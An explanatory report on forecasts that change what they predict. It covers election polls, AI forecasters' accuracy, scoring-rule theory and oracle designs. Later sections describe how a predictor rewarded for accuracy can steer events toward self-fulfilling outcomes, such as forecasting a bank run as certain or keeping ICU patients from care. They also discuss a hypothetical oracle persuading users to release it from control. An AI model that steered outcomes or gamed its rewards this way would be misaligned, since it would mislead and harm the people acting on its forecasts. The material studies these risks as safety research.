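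The harm is clearest when a poll is false or selected to mislead, because voters then act on information they would reject if they knew the truth. Even then, a blackout removes good polls as well as bad ones. Disclosure rules and quick checks address the problem more directly and apply to the whole campaign, including the months when a firm like Wedgewood can do damage.

Bans on publishing exit polls and early results until voting ends have much better support. Evidence from the French territories shows that news of a result can keep many people at home. These bans usually last only a few hours, and voters lose little because most have already voted by the time an exit poll could be published, and everyone can see the real result soon afterwards.

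## AI predictors already in use and how to measure their influence

A poll blackout limits what pollsters can publish, but an AI system can estimate who will win on any day of a campaign without interviewing voters, and it can give that estimate privately to anyone who asks. People have more reason to act on accurate estimates, and in 2026 the best AI forecasters roughly caught up with the best human ones.

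### How AI forecasters compare with people and markets

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that asks AI systems for the probabilities of future events. Nobody knows the outcomes yet, so the systems can't have learned them in training, as Epoch AI points out. Half the questions come from prediction markets and similar sites, and the other half from databases of figures such as share prices.

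According to Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the best AI systems score 68.8 on this forecasting test, where a perfect forecaster would score 100 and one who always answered 50% would score 50. The typical superforecaster, a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments, scores 68.9, and ordinary people average 62.8. AI systems reached parity with superforecasters a few months before November 2026, the central estimate in the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*.

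The superforecasters made their predictions in 2024, however, and the AI systems have been answering different questions since. The institute adjusts for difficulty, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* warns that the adjustment becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* makes the same complaint more forcefully. (Good Judgment sells human forecasts.)

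Another problem is that most entrants see a market price with each market question, taken ten days before their forecasts are due. Dominus (2026) calculates in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of the test's data, that a forecaster who copied this price would score about 70.9 on those questions. The institute's own AI models typically scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, so nearly all of their apparent skill came from the market. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the market. None did demonstrably better once Dominus corrected for the number of statistical comparisons, though the superforecasters and a system from the start-up Cassi came close.

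The forecasting website Metaculus makes a fairer comparison, because professionals and bots answer the same new questions at the same time and the bots can't see the professionals' answers. In the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed a team of ten professionals by 20 points per question. Metaculus reported a gap of 1.25 points in spring 2026, and *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reported a gap of 0.26 that summer. Chance could explain either of the last two gaps. In the summer, four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

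Markets are harder to beat. Harford reports that AI systems matched the market at forecasting interest-rate decisions. Flahavan's *AI Forecasting is Quietly Reaching Human Expert Level* reports that an AI forecaster built by the investment firm Bridgewater is less accurate than busy prediction markets, but that combining its forecast with the market price is more accurate than using the price alone. The AI's forecast must therefore contain some information that traders had missed.

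People can still do well on elections. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared the company's human forecasters with Polymarket on 16 races, using forecasts from the day before the vote. The forecasters had an average squared error of 0.086, and Polymarket had 0.101. These figures assume the Democrat won the uncalled race in Alaska, but the forecasters would also have been ahead if she lost. The sample is small, the company graded its own product, and no AI system took part.

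### Who asks, and what chatbots answer

Traders were among the first to use AI forecasters. In July 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* quoted a start-up founder who said his system had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. *Prediction Arena* (2026) tests AI models by having them trade real money on live markets. Trades like these can move the odds, so AI forecasts may reach people who have never consulted an AI.

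Anyone can now buy a forecast from an AI service. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, asked one called FutureSearch whether Americans would catch half as many colds by 2040. It gave a 7% chance, took five minutes and cost $8. A rival, Preseen, gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster gave 5% to 10%. A team of human superforecasters can cost thousands of dollars and take weeks, so until recently few people had a professional forecast for an everyday decision. Alexander expects businesses, political consultants and defence analysts to become regular users, but there is little public evidence of how much they use these services today.

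A voter is more likely to ask an ordinary chatbot than a specialised forecasting system. Ordinary chatbots are only about six months behind the specialised systems, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026). Their answers depend partly on company policy. During the 2024 US election campaign, Google restricted the election questions that its Gemini chatbot would answer, and OpenAI had ChatGPT refer people who asked about results to the Associated Press and Reuters. The answers also depend on how the question is worded. Astral Codex Ten suggests telling a standard chatbot to think like a superforecaster and reply with a probability.

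A chatbot that searches the web may also just repeat a poll average or a betting price. The existing forecast then reaches another reader, possibly without the sample size, the margin of error or the name of the pollster.

### Polls without respondents

Researchers have also used language models in place of the people who answer polls. In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle, Busby and colleagues gave GPT-3 the age, race, politics and other details of real participants in American election surveys and had it predict how each would vote. Its answers closely matched the participants' own for three presidential elections.

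Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024). They had ChatGPT answer as various kinds of Americans, and its average opinions of social groups were close to those in a real survey. But the answers varied too little from person to person, and the links between people's traits and their opinions were often wrong. Small changes in the prompt's wording changed the results, as did running the same prompt three months later.

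Both studies used models that are now old, and newer ones may do better. But a simulated voter can only reflect what the model learned in training or what is in its prompt. If a scandal changed many people's minds yesterday, a real poll could measure the change, while a simulation could only predict it. A simulated poll is therefore a forecast, and readers who mistake it for a survey will trust it too much.

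Researchers could try to estimate b, the strength of voters' reaction to a poll, by showing a poll to half of a group of simulated voters. But they would have to check the estimate against experiments on people, and those experiments give conflicting results on whether b is positive.

### More trust, fewer sources

A forecast's total effect depends on how many people see it, how many of those believe it and how strongly the believers react. If 60% of voters see a poll and half of them believe it, it can influence 30% of voters. If 20% see an AI forecast and 90% of them believe it, it can influence 18%. So an AI forecaster would need either very high trust or a very large audience to have as much effect as a well-publicised poll.

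In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander gives some reasons to expect people to place high trust in AI forecasts. An estimate of 11% seems natural from a machine but falsely precise from a human pundit, and a well-known AI brand is easier to cite than a group of anonymous superforecasters. But he also notes that many people don't bother to check claims with an AI, even when it would take only a moment.

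If many people rely on the same AI forecaster, they share its mistakes. Suppose ten pollsters each have a typical error of three points. If their errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the average of the ten polls has a typical error of only about one point. If everyone instead reads one AI forecast with a typical error of three points, nothing cancels. If each point of forecast error shifts the result by 0.3 points (b = 0.3), the AI forecast's error typically shifts the result by 0.9 points, compared with about 0.3 for the poll average. Real pollsters make some of the same mistakes, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

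Consulting several AI systems may not help much, because they may rely on the same market price. Dominus found that 77 of 531 sets of forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation above 0.95 with the market price. That doesn't prove the systems copied it, since good forecasters should often agree with a good market. But if several systems do rely on the same price, manipulating it could mislead all of them, and a person who checks three chatbots may take their agreement as independent confirmation.

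Chatbot answers are also private, unlike polls. Everyone can see and criticise the number a pollster publishes, while a chatbot may give two people different numbers because they phrased the question differently, and nobody else sees either. Strategic voters need to know what other voters expect, so a private answer should be less useful to them than a widely reported poll. Private answers may also lack the social effects, such as people urging their friends to vote, that Bursztyn and colleagues suspect raised Swiss turnout.

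But a private AI forecast can be about the person who reads it. Astral Codex Ten imagines asking an AI whether to marry someone and being told there is an 85% chance of divorce within five years. The person asking has a great deal of control over whether that forecast comes true, unlike a voter reading a poll.

### When one reader can decide

In an election with a million voters, one reader who changes sides moves each candidate's share by 0.0001 percentage points. Voters also have different thresholds for reacting, so a slightly higher forecast changes only a few minds, and the response function changes gradually. If a single person decides the outcome, the response function depends only on that person's threshold, and a tiny change in the forecast can make the outcome jump.

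In July 2026, Alexander asked two AI forecasters about the chance of a treaty between the United States and China to slow AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres. FutureSearch gave 1% and Preseen gave 2.2%. Alexander's movement had recently put its money and energy into getting such a treaty. He described an "uh oh" moment but did not lose hope, because he thought the question was too unusual for AI forecasters to handle well.

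Suppose instead that the campaign for a treaty depends on one foundation, which stops paying if the forecast is below 5%. The treaty has a 1% chance without the money and a 10% chance with it. Forecasts of 1% and 10% would then both be correct, because the foundation would stop paying after the first and keep paying after the second. Whoever chooses between them decides whether the campaign survives, and neither choice would hurt the forecaster's record.

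A powerful reader can also make every forecast wrong. For example, a security chief might add guards whenever the forecast chance of an attack is 20% or more, and the guards might cut the actual chance from 30% to 5%. A forecast below 20% would then be too low, because the chance would stay at 30%, and a forecast of 20% or more would be too high, because the chance would fall to 5%.

The polling evidence sets no upper limit on effects like these. Forecasts could move voters by one point on average and still have a decisive effect on an official such as Comey, who suspected that forecasts of a Clinton victory had influenced his letter to Congress. Powerful people have advisers and strong reasons to question a number, as Alexander did, but they may also ask an AI about decisions for which there are no other forecasts to compare.

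### Measuring influence

Moritz Hardt, Meena Jagadeesan and Celestine Mendler-Dünner proposed a measure of influence in 2022 that they called performative power. Fybish and Susnjak (2025), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of research on performative prediction, describe it as a measure of the impact that firms can have on people's behaviour. In simplified form, it is

P = the maximum over f of the average of |z(f) − z|.

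Here z is what a person does now, z(f) is what the same person would do if the firm switched to algorithm f, and the average covers everyone the firm serves. The maximum is over all algorithms the firm could choose.

The formula uses the size of each person's change and ignores its direction, so opposite reactions don't cancel. In the earlier example of an electorate of a million people, a poll kept 30,000 voters at home and made 15,000 switch sides, yet the margin stayed the same. If each changed decision counts as 1, the pollster's performative power is at least 4.5%, because publishing the poll instead of nothing changed 45,000 decisions. Performative power doesn't measure whether the changes were good for anyone.

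A firm's record of accuracy can't reveal its performative power. Suppose a bank predicts that 20% of one group of customers and 5% of another will default, and exactly those shares do. The predictions may have had no effect. Or only 10% and 2.5% might have defaulted without the predictions, and each percentage point of predicted risk added half a point of actual risk through higher interest rates. Both explanations fit the bank's records. More records of the same kind can't distinguish between them, because the bank always makes the same prediction for the same kind of customer.

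*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) proves that data from a fixed prediction rule generally can't distinguish between the two explanations. One remedy is to vary the predictions at random. If the bank gave some customers in the first group a prediction of 10% and a matching interest rate, 20% of them would still default under the first explanation, but only 15% under the second. The bank also has to record each prediction, but many organisations keep only the customer's details and the outcome.

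Ignoring the effect causes errors when a firm changes its model. In the second explanation, if a new model rates some customers ten points lower than the old one did, their default rate will be five points lower than the old data suggested. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that these errors grow with the strength of people's reaction and the difference between the models.

Their method assumes each person responds only to their own prediction. This assumption is reasonable for loans, but voters talk to each other and often read the same forecast. A chatbot company that wanted to measure its effect on turnout could show forecasts in some randomly chosen towns and withhold them in others, then compare official turnout. It would need a very large number of users to detect an effect as small as the one in Switzerland. It should also avoid inventing forecasts, which would deceive voters in a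 real election. Withholding a forecast, or changing only how it looks, is easier to justify.

For powerful readers, the company could show forecasts for some decisions and withhold them for others. A foundation that reviews 1,000 grant applications a year could see forecasts for a random half of them. If it rejected projects with low forecasts much more often when it could see the forecasts, they would be changing what gets funded.

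### Search results and school warnings

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt ran a similar experiment on web search for *An Engine Not a Camera* (2024). A search engine ranks pages by predicting what people want, and people tend to click on whatever comes first. The researchers built a browser extension that randomly rearranged the results its users saw. They analysed tens of thousands of clicks and found that a page lost many of its clicks when the extension moved it down from the top. Using clicks to judge a ranking therefore partly measures the search engine's own influence.

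Clicking a link takes little thought, so people may follow a ranking more readily than they would follow a forecast when voting. The users had also volunteered to install the extension, so other people may behave differently.

Wisconsin's public schools use an AI system that estimates each student's risk of dropping out and labels it low, moderate or high, so that staff can help the right students. *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) evaluated nearly a decade of the system's data and found that the predictions were accurate but had little visible effect. To measure the effect, the study compared students just above and just below the cut-offs between labels, who were almost identical except for the label their schools saw.

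The system ranked students' risk well. It may have raised graduation rates by a few per cent, but Perdomo and colleagues couldn't rule out that it had no effect. Any effect may have been small because schools lacked the money or staff to act on the warnings, or because what they did made little difference. They also found that schools could target help about as well by using information on students' schools and districts instead of individual predictions.

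The comparison covers only students near a cut-off and measures the effect of receiving a different label, so it could miss a benefit that all students shared. Still, a very accurate forecast can change little if nobody who reads it can or will act on it.

### Choices for whoever runs the forecaster

The polling evidence supports waiting to publish a forecast when it is nearly certain and some people have yet to act, since knowing the result kept many French overseas voters at home. An AI company could hold back its estimates of who has won until voting ends, which would delay them by only a few hours. Withholding forecasts for the whole campaign is harder to defend because ordinary polls have smaller effects, some of which voters would welcome. People who can't get a forecast from one chatbot can also ask another or look up the betting odds.

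AI forecasters usually answer in probabilities, the format that discouraged voting in Westwood's game. Adding the expected vote share would probably stop people from confusing the two numbers, but it might not keep turnout from falling, because players in that game saw both. For an election, a chatbot could instead give the expected vote share with its likely range, and give the probability only to people who ask for it.

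Boukouras's experiment with selected polls showed that disclosing methods helps less than one might hope. FutureSearch cited 212 sources for its forecast about colds, and few readers will open them. A short statement that the forecast mainly follows a betting price would be more useful, as would the main reasons for the forecast. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), who works with Preseen, argues that decision-makers need to know why something is likely and what would change that.

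Releasing a forecast to everyone at once stops traders and campaigns from profiting by seeing it first. It can also reduce inequality among voters, as national polls seem to have done in Switzerland. But a simultaneous release may have a larger total effect than the same forecast given to scattered individuals, because people discuss it and react together. A company therefore can't fully combine equal access with little influence.

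Forecasters should also state whether a forecast accounts for its own effect. In the earlier election example with b = 0.3, that effect was less than one point, so most readers could ignore it. In the treaty example, the forecast could be 1% or 10%, depending on what the foundation paying for the campaign decides to do. Two forecasts, one for each decision, would be more useful to the foundation.

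Alexander reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI systems about a year earlier, they did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Even a correct conditional forecast can mislead readers about causes. If a bad economy helps the Democrats win, a forecaster may rightly expect a worse economy after a Democratic victory, even though the victory didn't cause it. The institute is testing whether AI systems can tell causation from correlation in the strategy game *Freeciv*, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one thing and see what happens.

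### When accuracy and welfare conflict

Hospitals use models to predict which patients will soon be readmitted. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 40% risk of readmission, and the hospital checks on all of them at home, so that only 20 return. The model looks badly wrong because the hospital used its forecast to prevent readmissions. Fybish and Susnjak contrast this with models that predict death. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient who is predicted to die, the patient may die because of the forecast, which makes the model look accurate.

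Their review describes two broad responses to the problem. One treats influence as potentially useful and judges a forecast partly by its effects, while the other tries to predict people's reactions and correct for them. The philosopher Donal Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because forecasters who choose numbers for their effects may lose credibility, and those who only try to cancel their influence may give up the chance to do good. A hospital can partly avoid this dilemma by reporting a patient's risk both with and without extra care.

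Rostami-Tabar, Greene and colleagues interviewed 21 forecasting experts from universities and industry about the harm that forecasts can do for *Good intentions, unintended consequences* (2025). One expert had met people so fascinated by making forecasts that they didn't necessarily think about how others would use them. The study also mentions a Google data scientist who thought flawed forecasts had contributed to Target's collapse in Canada, where the retailer lost $2.1 billion and closed 133 stores.

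Interviews can identify kinds of harm but can't show how common they are, and experts may know little about people who never complained. Rostami-Tabar and colleagues suggest that such harm often goes unnoticed because organisations make many forecasts in private, and because forecasts about large groups may hurt each person too little for anyone to object. They also ask what would have happened if nobody had published the forecast, which is hard to answer without an experiment.

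## Why a predictor rewarded for accuracy may steer events

Many developers now train AI forecasters by rewarding accuracy. A forecast that changes an event can make the event easier to predict, so a system trained this way might learn to give forecasts that help cause the outcomes they predict, even if nobody intended it to. Whether this happens depends on how developers score the forecasts and which outcomes they score them against.

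### Why honest forecasts normally score best

The most common score is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives an event an 80% chance scores 0.04 if it happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

If the true probability is q and the forecaster reports p, the expected loss is

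q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

On the right, (p − q)² is the penalty for misreporting, which is zero only if the report is correct. The other term, q(1 − q), measures how unpredictable the event is, from zero for a certainty to 0.25 for an even chance. If the forecast can't affect the event, the forecaster controls only the penalty, so an honest report minimizes the expected loss. For an event with a 60% chance, reporting 60% gives an expected loss of 0.24, while reporting 80% gives 0.28. A scoring rule is called proper if no other report does better than an honest one, and strictly proper if every other report does worse.

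Most research on scoring rules assumes that forecasts don't affect events. John McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes. When forecasts do affect events, a forecaster can also lower its expected loss by making the event more predictable.

### When exaggeration pays

Suppose that publishing a forecast p gives an event the probability

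q = ap + (1 − a) × 0.6.

Here a measures how strongly the event reacts, as b did for vote shares. A report of 60% is self-consistent and has an expected loss of 0.24. If the forecaster exaggerates by d, so that p = 0.6 + d, the event's probability becomes 0.6 + ad and the report is wrong by (1 − a)d. Putting these into the formula for the expected loss gives

(1 − a)²d² + (0.6 + ad)(0.4 − ad) = 0.24 − 0.2ad + (1 − 2a)d².

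When d is small, d² is much smaller, so the term −0.2ad dominates and a slight exaggeration lowers the loss for any positive a. If a is well below 0.5, the d² term soon offsets this reduction as d grows, and the loss is lowest at d = 0.1a/(1 − 2a). With a = 0.3, d is 0.075. The best-scoring report is therefore 67.5%, the event's probability is 62.25%, and the expected loss is 0.23775. Misreporting adds about 0.0028 to the expected loss, but making the event more predictable reduces it by about 0.0050.

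| Strength of reaction (a) | Best-scoring report | Resulting probability | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 0.1 | 61.3% | 60.1% | 0.240 |
| 0.3 | 67.5% | 62.3% | 0.238 |
| 0.4 | 80% | 68% | 0.232 |
| 0.5 | 100% | 80% | 0.200 |
| 0.6 | 100% | 84% | 0.160 |

At a = 0.5 the d² term disappears, and above 0.5 it becomes negative. The expected-loss curve then bends downwards at both ends, so the best report is always 0% or 100%. In this example the best report already reaches the 100% limit at a = 4/9. The change at 0.5 is clearer for an event with an even chance, where a report of 50% is the best one when a is below 0.5 and the worst when a is above it.

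Exaggerating lowers the loss by a third when a = 0.6, but by less than 1% when a = 0.3, so in that case training might never lead the predictor to exaggerate.

In a close election, *a* could be large even if a forecast moves few votes. In the earlier example, the candidate with a two-point lead had about a 75% chance of winning, and another half a point would raise this to about 80%. If raising the published chance by ten points added half a point to the lead, *a* would be about 0.5. If the forecast instead made the leader's supporters complacent, *a* would be negative, and the predictor would score best by understating the leader's chance.

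### How far the best report can be from an honest one

The formula for q comes from *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, which proves that switching to another strictly proper score doesn't solve the problem, because some other report still scores better than the honest forecast unless that forecast is 0%, 50% or 100%. The paper also studies events that become less certain when the forecast is nearly certain. Suppose a candidate would have a 90% chance of winning if forecasters called the race a toss-up, but confident forecasts keep supporters at home. In the paper's model, the self-consistent forecast is about 78%. The best-scoring report is about 70%, because it keeps more supporters voting and raises the candidate's chance to 84%.

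*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives limits on the size of such errors. With the Brier score and two possible outcomes, the error in the best report is at most a times the report's distance from 50%. In the example with a = 0.3, the report is 17.5 points from 50%, so the limit is 5.25 points, which equals the actual error.

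With a = 0.3, the error can't exceed 15 points, because no report is more than 50 points from 50%. The error reaches 15 points if the self-consistent forecast is about 79%. The best-scoring report is then 100%, but the event happens only 85% of the time after that report. The largest possible error grows until a = 0.5 and then shrinks, because the forecast's stronger influence brings the event's probability closer to the forecast.

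Oesterheld and colleagues also simulated events with five possible outcomes, using 948 randomly generated response functions. On average, the best-scoring report was off by the equivalent of moving about seven points of probability from one outcome to another. Its distance from the self-consistent forecast was larger, equivalent to about 11 points. Because the response functions were simple and random, the results show that large errors are easy to produce, but not how common they would be in practice.

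The score can also favour a bad outcome over a good one. In an example from the same paper, a newspaper's AI predicts whether savers will rush to withdraw their money from a bank, and savers read the forecast. If the AI forecast 10%, 60% or 90%, the chance of a bank run would match the forecast. But an AI that found the forecast with the best expected Brier score would choose 100%, which would make the chance of a run 94.6%. Its expected loss would be 0.054, compared with 0.09 for an honest forecast of 10%, which would make a run unlikely.

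### Scores designed for influential forecasts

For events with two outcomes, a designer who knows a limit on how strongly events react to forecasts can choose a scoring rule that makes the forecaster's best report as close to honest as they want. Oesterheld and colleagues prove this with rules in which the penalty for a mistake grows exponentially with the forecast. Near any given forecast, misreporting then lowers the score by more than the forecaster could gain by changing the event.

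The drawback is that the score penalizes some mistakes far more than others. With a = 0.3, keeping the error to one point requires penalties about 150 times as large near 67% as near 50%. Halving the allowed error raises that ratio to about 22,000. A model trained on such a score might hardly learn to predict events with an even chance, because the penalties for mistakes about them would be almost zero. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every score that keeps errors this small has the same kind of problem.

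An exponential score also gives the forecaster a reason to prefer one self-consistent forecast over another. In the bank example, the forecaster scores better with the forecast near 90% or the one near 10%, depending on whether the designer makes the penalties grow with the chance of a run or with the chance of no run.

With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error as small as the designer wants. When the reaction to a forecast is weak, the smallest error the designer can guarantee is roughly proportional to the strength of that reaction. It is therefore harder to limit the error in a forecast of which of three candidates will win than in a forecast of whether a particular candidate will win.

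### Past outcomes and live outcomes

All of these results describe a forecaster that accounts for its own influence and finds the report that will score best. Training doesn't necessarily produce such a forecaster. If developers train a model on past events, nothing it reports during training can change the outcomes. If they have it forecast future events and reward it according to what happens, the reward includes any accuracy it gains by influencing those events.

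AI safety researchers debated this in 2019 after Abram Demski published "The Parable of Predict-O-Matic", a story about a prediction machine. In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)* (2019), John Maxwell argued that such a machine would not look for self-fulfilling forecasts by default. A stock analyst who thinks a company is overvalued may realise that saying so would bring the price down, and then look for a prediction that would still be accurate once published. Maxwell thought a system that only looks for patterns in data would have no reason to take this extra step.

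Lukas Finnveden replied that if developers graded the machine's forecasts against what happened afterwards, training would favour versions whose forecasts came true. The two then realised that Maxwell had been imagining training on past data, while Finnveden had been imagining training on live outcomes. Finnveden added that developers might start using live outcomes and believe that nothing important had changed.

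Live training can produce self-consistent forecasts without rewarding a system for making events predictable. Oesterheld and colleagues show that this happens if each update treats the latest outcome as given and moves the forecast towards it. In the bank example, a forecast that starts at 50% would settle at 10%, and one that starts at 70% would settle at 90%. Neither would reach 100%, because savers' behaviour would not make failure certain. The forecasts would be honest, but the bank's chance of failure would depend on where training happened to start.

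Vanessa Kosoy described a case in which a machine comes to favor the same prediction wherever it starts. If it predicts A, A happens 99% of the time and B 1% of the time. If it predicts B, B always happens. The machine doesn't account for its own influence, so it makes each prediction at random, in proportion to its estimate of how often each outcome occurs. When it predicts each outcome half the time, B happens 50.5% of the time, so it starts to predict B slightly more often. Eventually it predicts B almost every time, although it was never rewarded for changing outcomes.

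### Steering without live rewards

A model trained only on past data might still learn to steer events. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) suggests that it could learn to choose answers by estimating how well each would score, and continue to do so once its answers affect events. To steer, the model would need to understand that its own answer is one of the causes of what happens. In the 2019 debate, the commenter evhub thought a model would likely understand this if its data included enough about itself, because training favours simple models, and it is simpler for a model to use the same machinery to make predictions and to predict its own behaviour. Maxwell doubted that a model would recognise itself in this way, and neither had experimental evidence.

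In Hudson's medical example, an intensive care unit gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. One type of patient has a 90% risk without extra care and a 20% risk with it. As with the security chief who added guards, no forecast can come true, because a forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20% and any other forecast leaves it at 90%. Ordinary training would keep moving the forecast back and forth across the threshold, so some of these patients would get the extra care. A system that found the best-scoring forecast would predict exactly 70%, and none of them would get it.

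### Choosing the model with the best record

A company could also introduce an incentive to steer when it decides which models to keep. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tested this with a program that repeatedly guesses two random numbers, each averaging zero. Guessing zero for both is best in any single round. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number is certain to be zero in the next round. The program can therefore make the next round easier to predict by guessing badly in the current one.

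Programs that learned by ordinary gradient descent, which adjusts a model to reduce its current error, guessed close to zero as intended. Krueger and colleagues then trained many copies side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Many programs now learned to guess too high. Some copies had presumably done so by chance, had easier rounds afterwards and so survived the selection. The effect was stronger with more copies and more frequent selection.

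This behavior may also have causes other than selection between copies. In another test, a program could give up half a point to gain a full point in the next round, but the researchers had set it to maximize only the current round's score. Programs using Q-learning, a common learning method, still made the sacrifice 80–90% of the time in three of five runs. Because the program usually repeated its last choice, it tended to make the sacrifice in rounds where the previous sacrifice had already raised its score, so it learned to associate sacrificing with high scores.

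Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news site that predicts which articles people will click. Selecting the most accurate copies of the predictor improved the predictions but also made readers' interests change faster and further. This shows that selecting for accuracy can increase such changes, but not how much this happens on real sites, because the researchers designed the simulation so that recommendations would change readers. The increase appeared only in models that were right more than about 60% of the time, which suggests that weak models can't exploit their influence.

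The danger for a company that offers forecasts depends on how it compares its models. Suppose one model reports 60% for the earlier event with a = 0.6 in one country, and another reports 100% for the same kind of event in a similar country. Their expected losses are 0.24 and 0.16, so the company would keep the model that overstates the probability. If both models instead forecast the same event and the public follows their average of 80%, the event has a 72% chance. The model reporting 60% then has the lower expected loss, 0.216 compared with 0.28, because both models benefit equally from the event becoming more predictable.

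*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) warns that choosing between versions of a model by their prediction errors after release would create pressure to steer events. It proposes training and selecting a predictor only on fixed data to avoid this.

### Language models trained to forecast

Developers of language models already use Brier scores as rewards. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model this way on more than 110,000 Polymarket questions. The answers were known, so the model could not have affected the events.

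*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained models on live outcomes instead. At 8 pm each day, the system gave three small open models up to 500 questions about the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas would be 84–85°F. The models searched the web and reported probabilities. The following evening, the system looked up the answers, rewarded the models according to their Brier scores and updated the models. Over eight days, their forecasts became more accurate and better calibrated.

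The models had almost no opportunity to steer events. They could only search the web and report a number, which can't change an outcome such as the weather in Dallas. The training method also did little to reward steering. It compared four answers to the same question with the same outcome, so an answer could earn a higher reward than the others by being closer to that outcome, but not by making the outcome easier to predict.

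This protection could disappear if developers compared rewards across different events, or published the forecasts and kept the model with the best record. *AlphaBet* (2026), for instance, trains an agent to maximise its total score over several forecast dates, and proves that this amounts to closing two gaps, one in the agent's information and one in the honesty of its reports. If the agent's forecasts influenced events, it could also raise its score by making those events more predictable, and an early forecast that did this would make later forecasts easier too.

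So far, no one seems to have reported a language model steering the events it was trained to forecast. This is only weak evidence that such models won't steer, because those in the published experiments had little or no influence over the events they forecast. Hudson's experiment comes closest, but it used small neural networks in an artificial setting. The networks predicted the results of eight possible actions, and a simulated decision-maker used the predictions to choose one. Hudson deliberately trained the networks to take account of their effect on this choice. They became more accurate about the actions the decision-maker chose and less accurate about actions overall, because they learned to push the choice towards predictable actions. The decision-maker got worse results than when Hudson removed the incentive to influence its choice.

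Extreme forecasts alone do not prove that a model is steering events. *Advancing Event Forecasting through Massive Training of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that long training on outcomes can push forecasts towards 0% or 100%, even for events that have already happened. The paper describes this as a sign that a model has stopped searching and reasoning properly.

A better test would be to publish a random half of a model's forecasts, tell the model in advance which ones, and compare each half with what happened. A model that was just overconfident would make forecasts that were too extreme in both halves, while one that had learned to steer would do so mainly in the published half. With a = 0.3, for example, events it publicly gave a 67.5% chance would happen only about 62% of the time.

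## Designs for oracles whose answers are acted on

Publishing a random half of a model's forecasts can reveal steering only after developers have trained the model. Several researchers have instead tried to design oracles (AI systems that only answer questions) that gain nothing by steering events.

### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

In *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) make the deliberately pessimistic assumption that the oracle is far more intelligent than its users and could give at least one answer that would persuade them to release it from their control. If release brings the highest possible reward, an oracle that maximises its reward will give such an answer.

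Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle removes the incentive with a random draw. A user asks a question that a machine can check later, such as what share of the vote a candidate will get, and the oracle commits to an answer. Usually the system ends the session with a reward of zero before the user reads the answer. Occasionally the system hides the answer from everyone, waits for the result and rewards the oracle using a proper scoring rule. They call this event an erasure.

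Only hidden answers earn a reward, so the oracle does best by reporting

E(F | E),

the expected value of the quantity F given the erasure E. A manipulative answer gains nothing, because nobody reads the answers that count. This holds only if the oracle can't tamper with the machine that does the scoring.

In the earlier vote-share example, a candidate gets 52% without a forecast and 52 + b(f − 50) after a forecast of f%. A counterfactual oracle answers 52%. Once people read that, she gets 52.6% if b = 0.3 and 51.4% if b = −0.3, so the answer is off by 0.6 points either way. The error grows with the forecast's distance from 50%. For a candidate who would get 60% without a forecast, the error would be three points.

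Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the same problem with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 imaginary companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have earned 6 earned 7.8 if people read a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for hidden predictions but not for the ones people read. A prediction of 10.5 for that company would have come true, but a counterfactual oracle is not rewarded for giving it.

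A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer. An unpublished poll also measures what would happen without a forecast, so it is a private prediction in Grunberg and Modigliani's sense. But people read nearly all of the oracle's answers, and those answers don't account for the effect of being read. Ordinary published polls have the same flaw, because respondents answer before they can read the result. An election forecaster who switched from polls to a counterfactual oracle would therefore lose no accuracy because of this flaw.

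The main drawback is that the oracle learns only when its answers are erased. If the system hid one answer in 100, a forecaster covering all 435 US House races would get about four scored answers per election. Users also have to accept losing those answers. If they responded to an erasure by asking a second oracle, the first might predict this, and its answer would then describe a world in which people had read the second oracle's forecast. Questions about actions are also awkward to score. An answer to "Will this treatment work?" can be scored only if someone gives the treatment even though the answer is hidden.

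Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) raise a harder problem in *Conditioning Predictive Models*. An AI system's answer may affect the world indirectly even if nobody reads it, because other AI systems may predict that answer and people may read their predictions. This is plausible for elections, where several AI forecasters may rely on the same data and betting prices.

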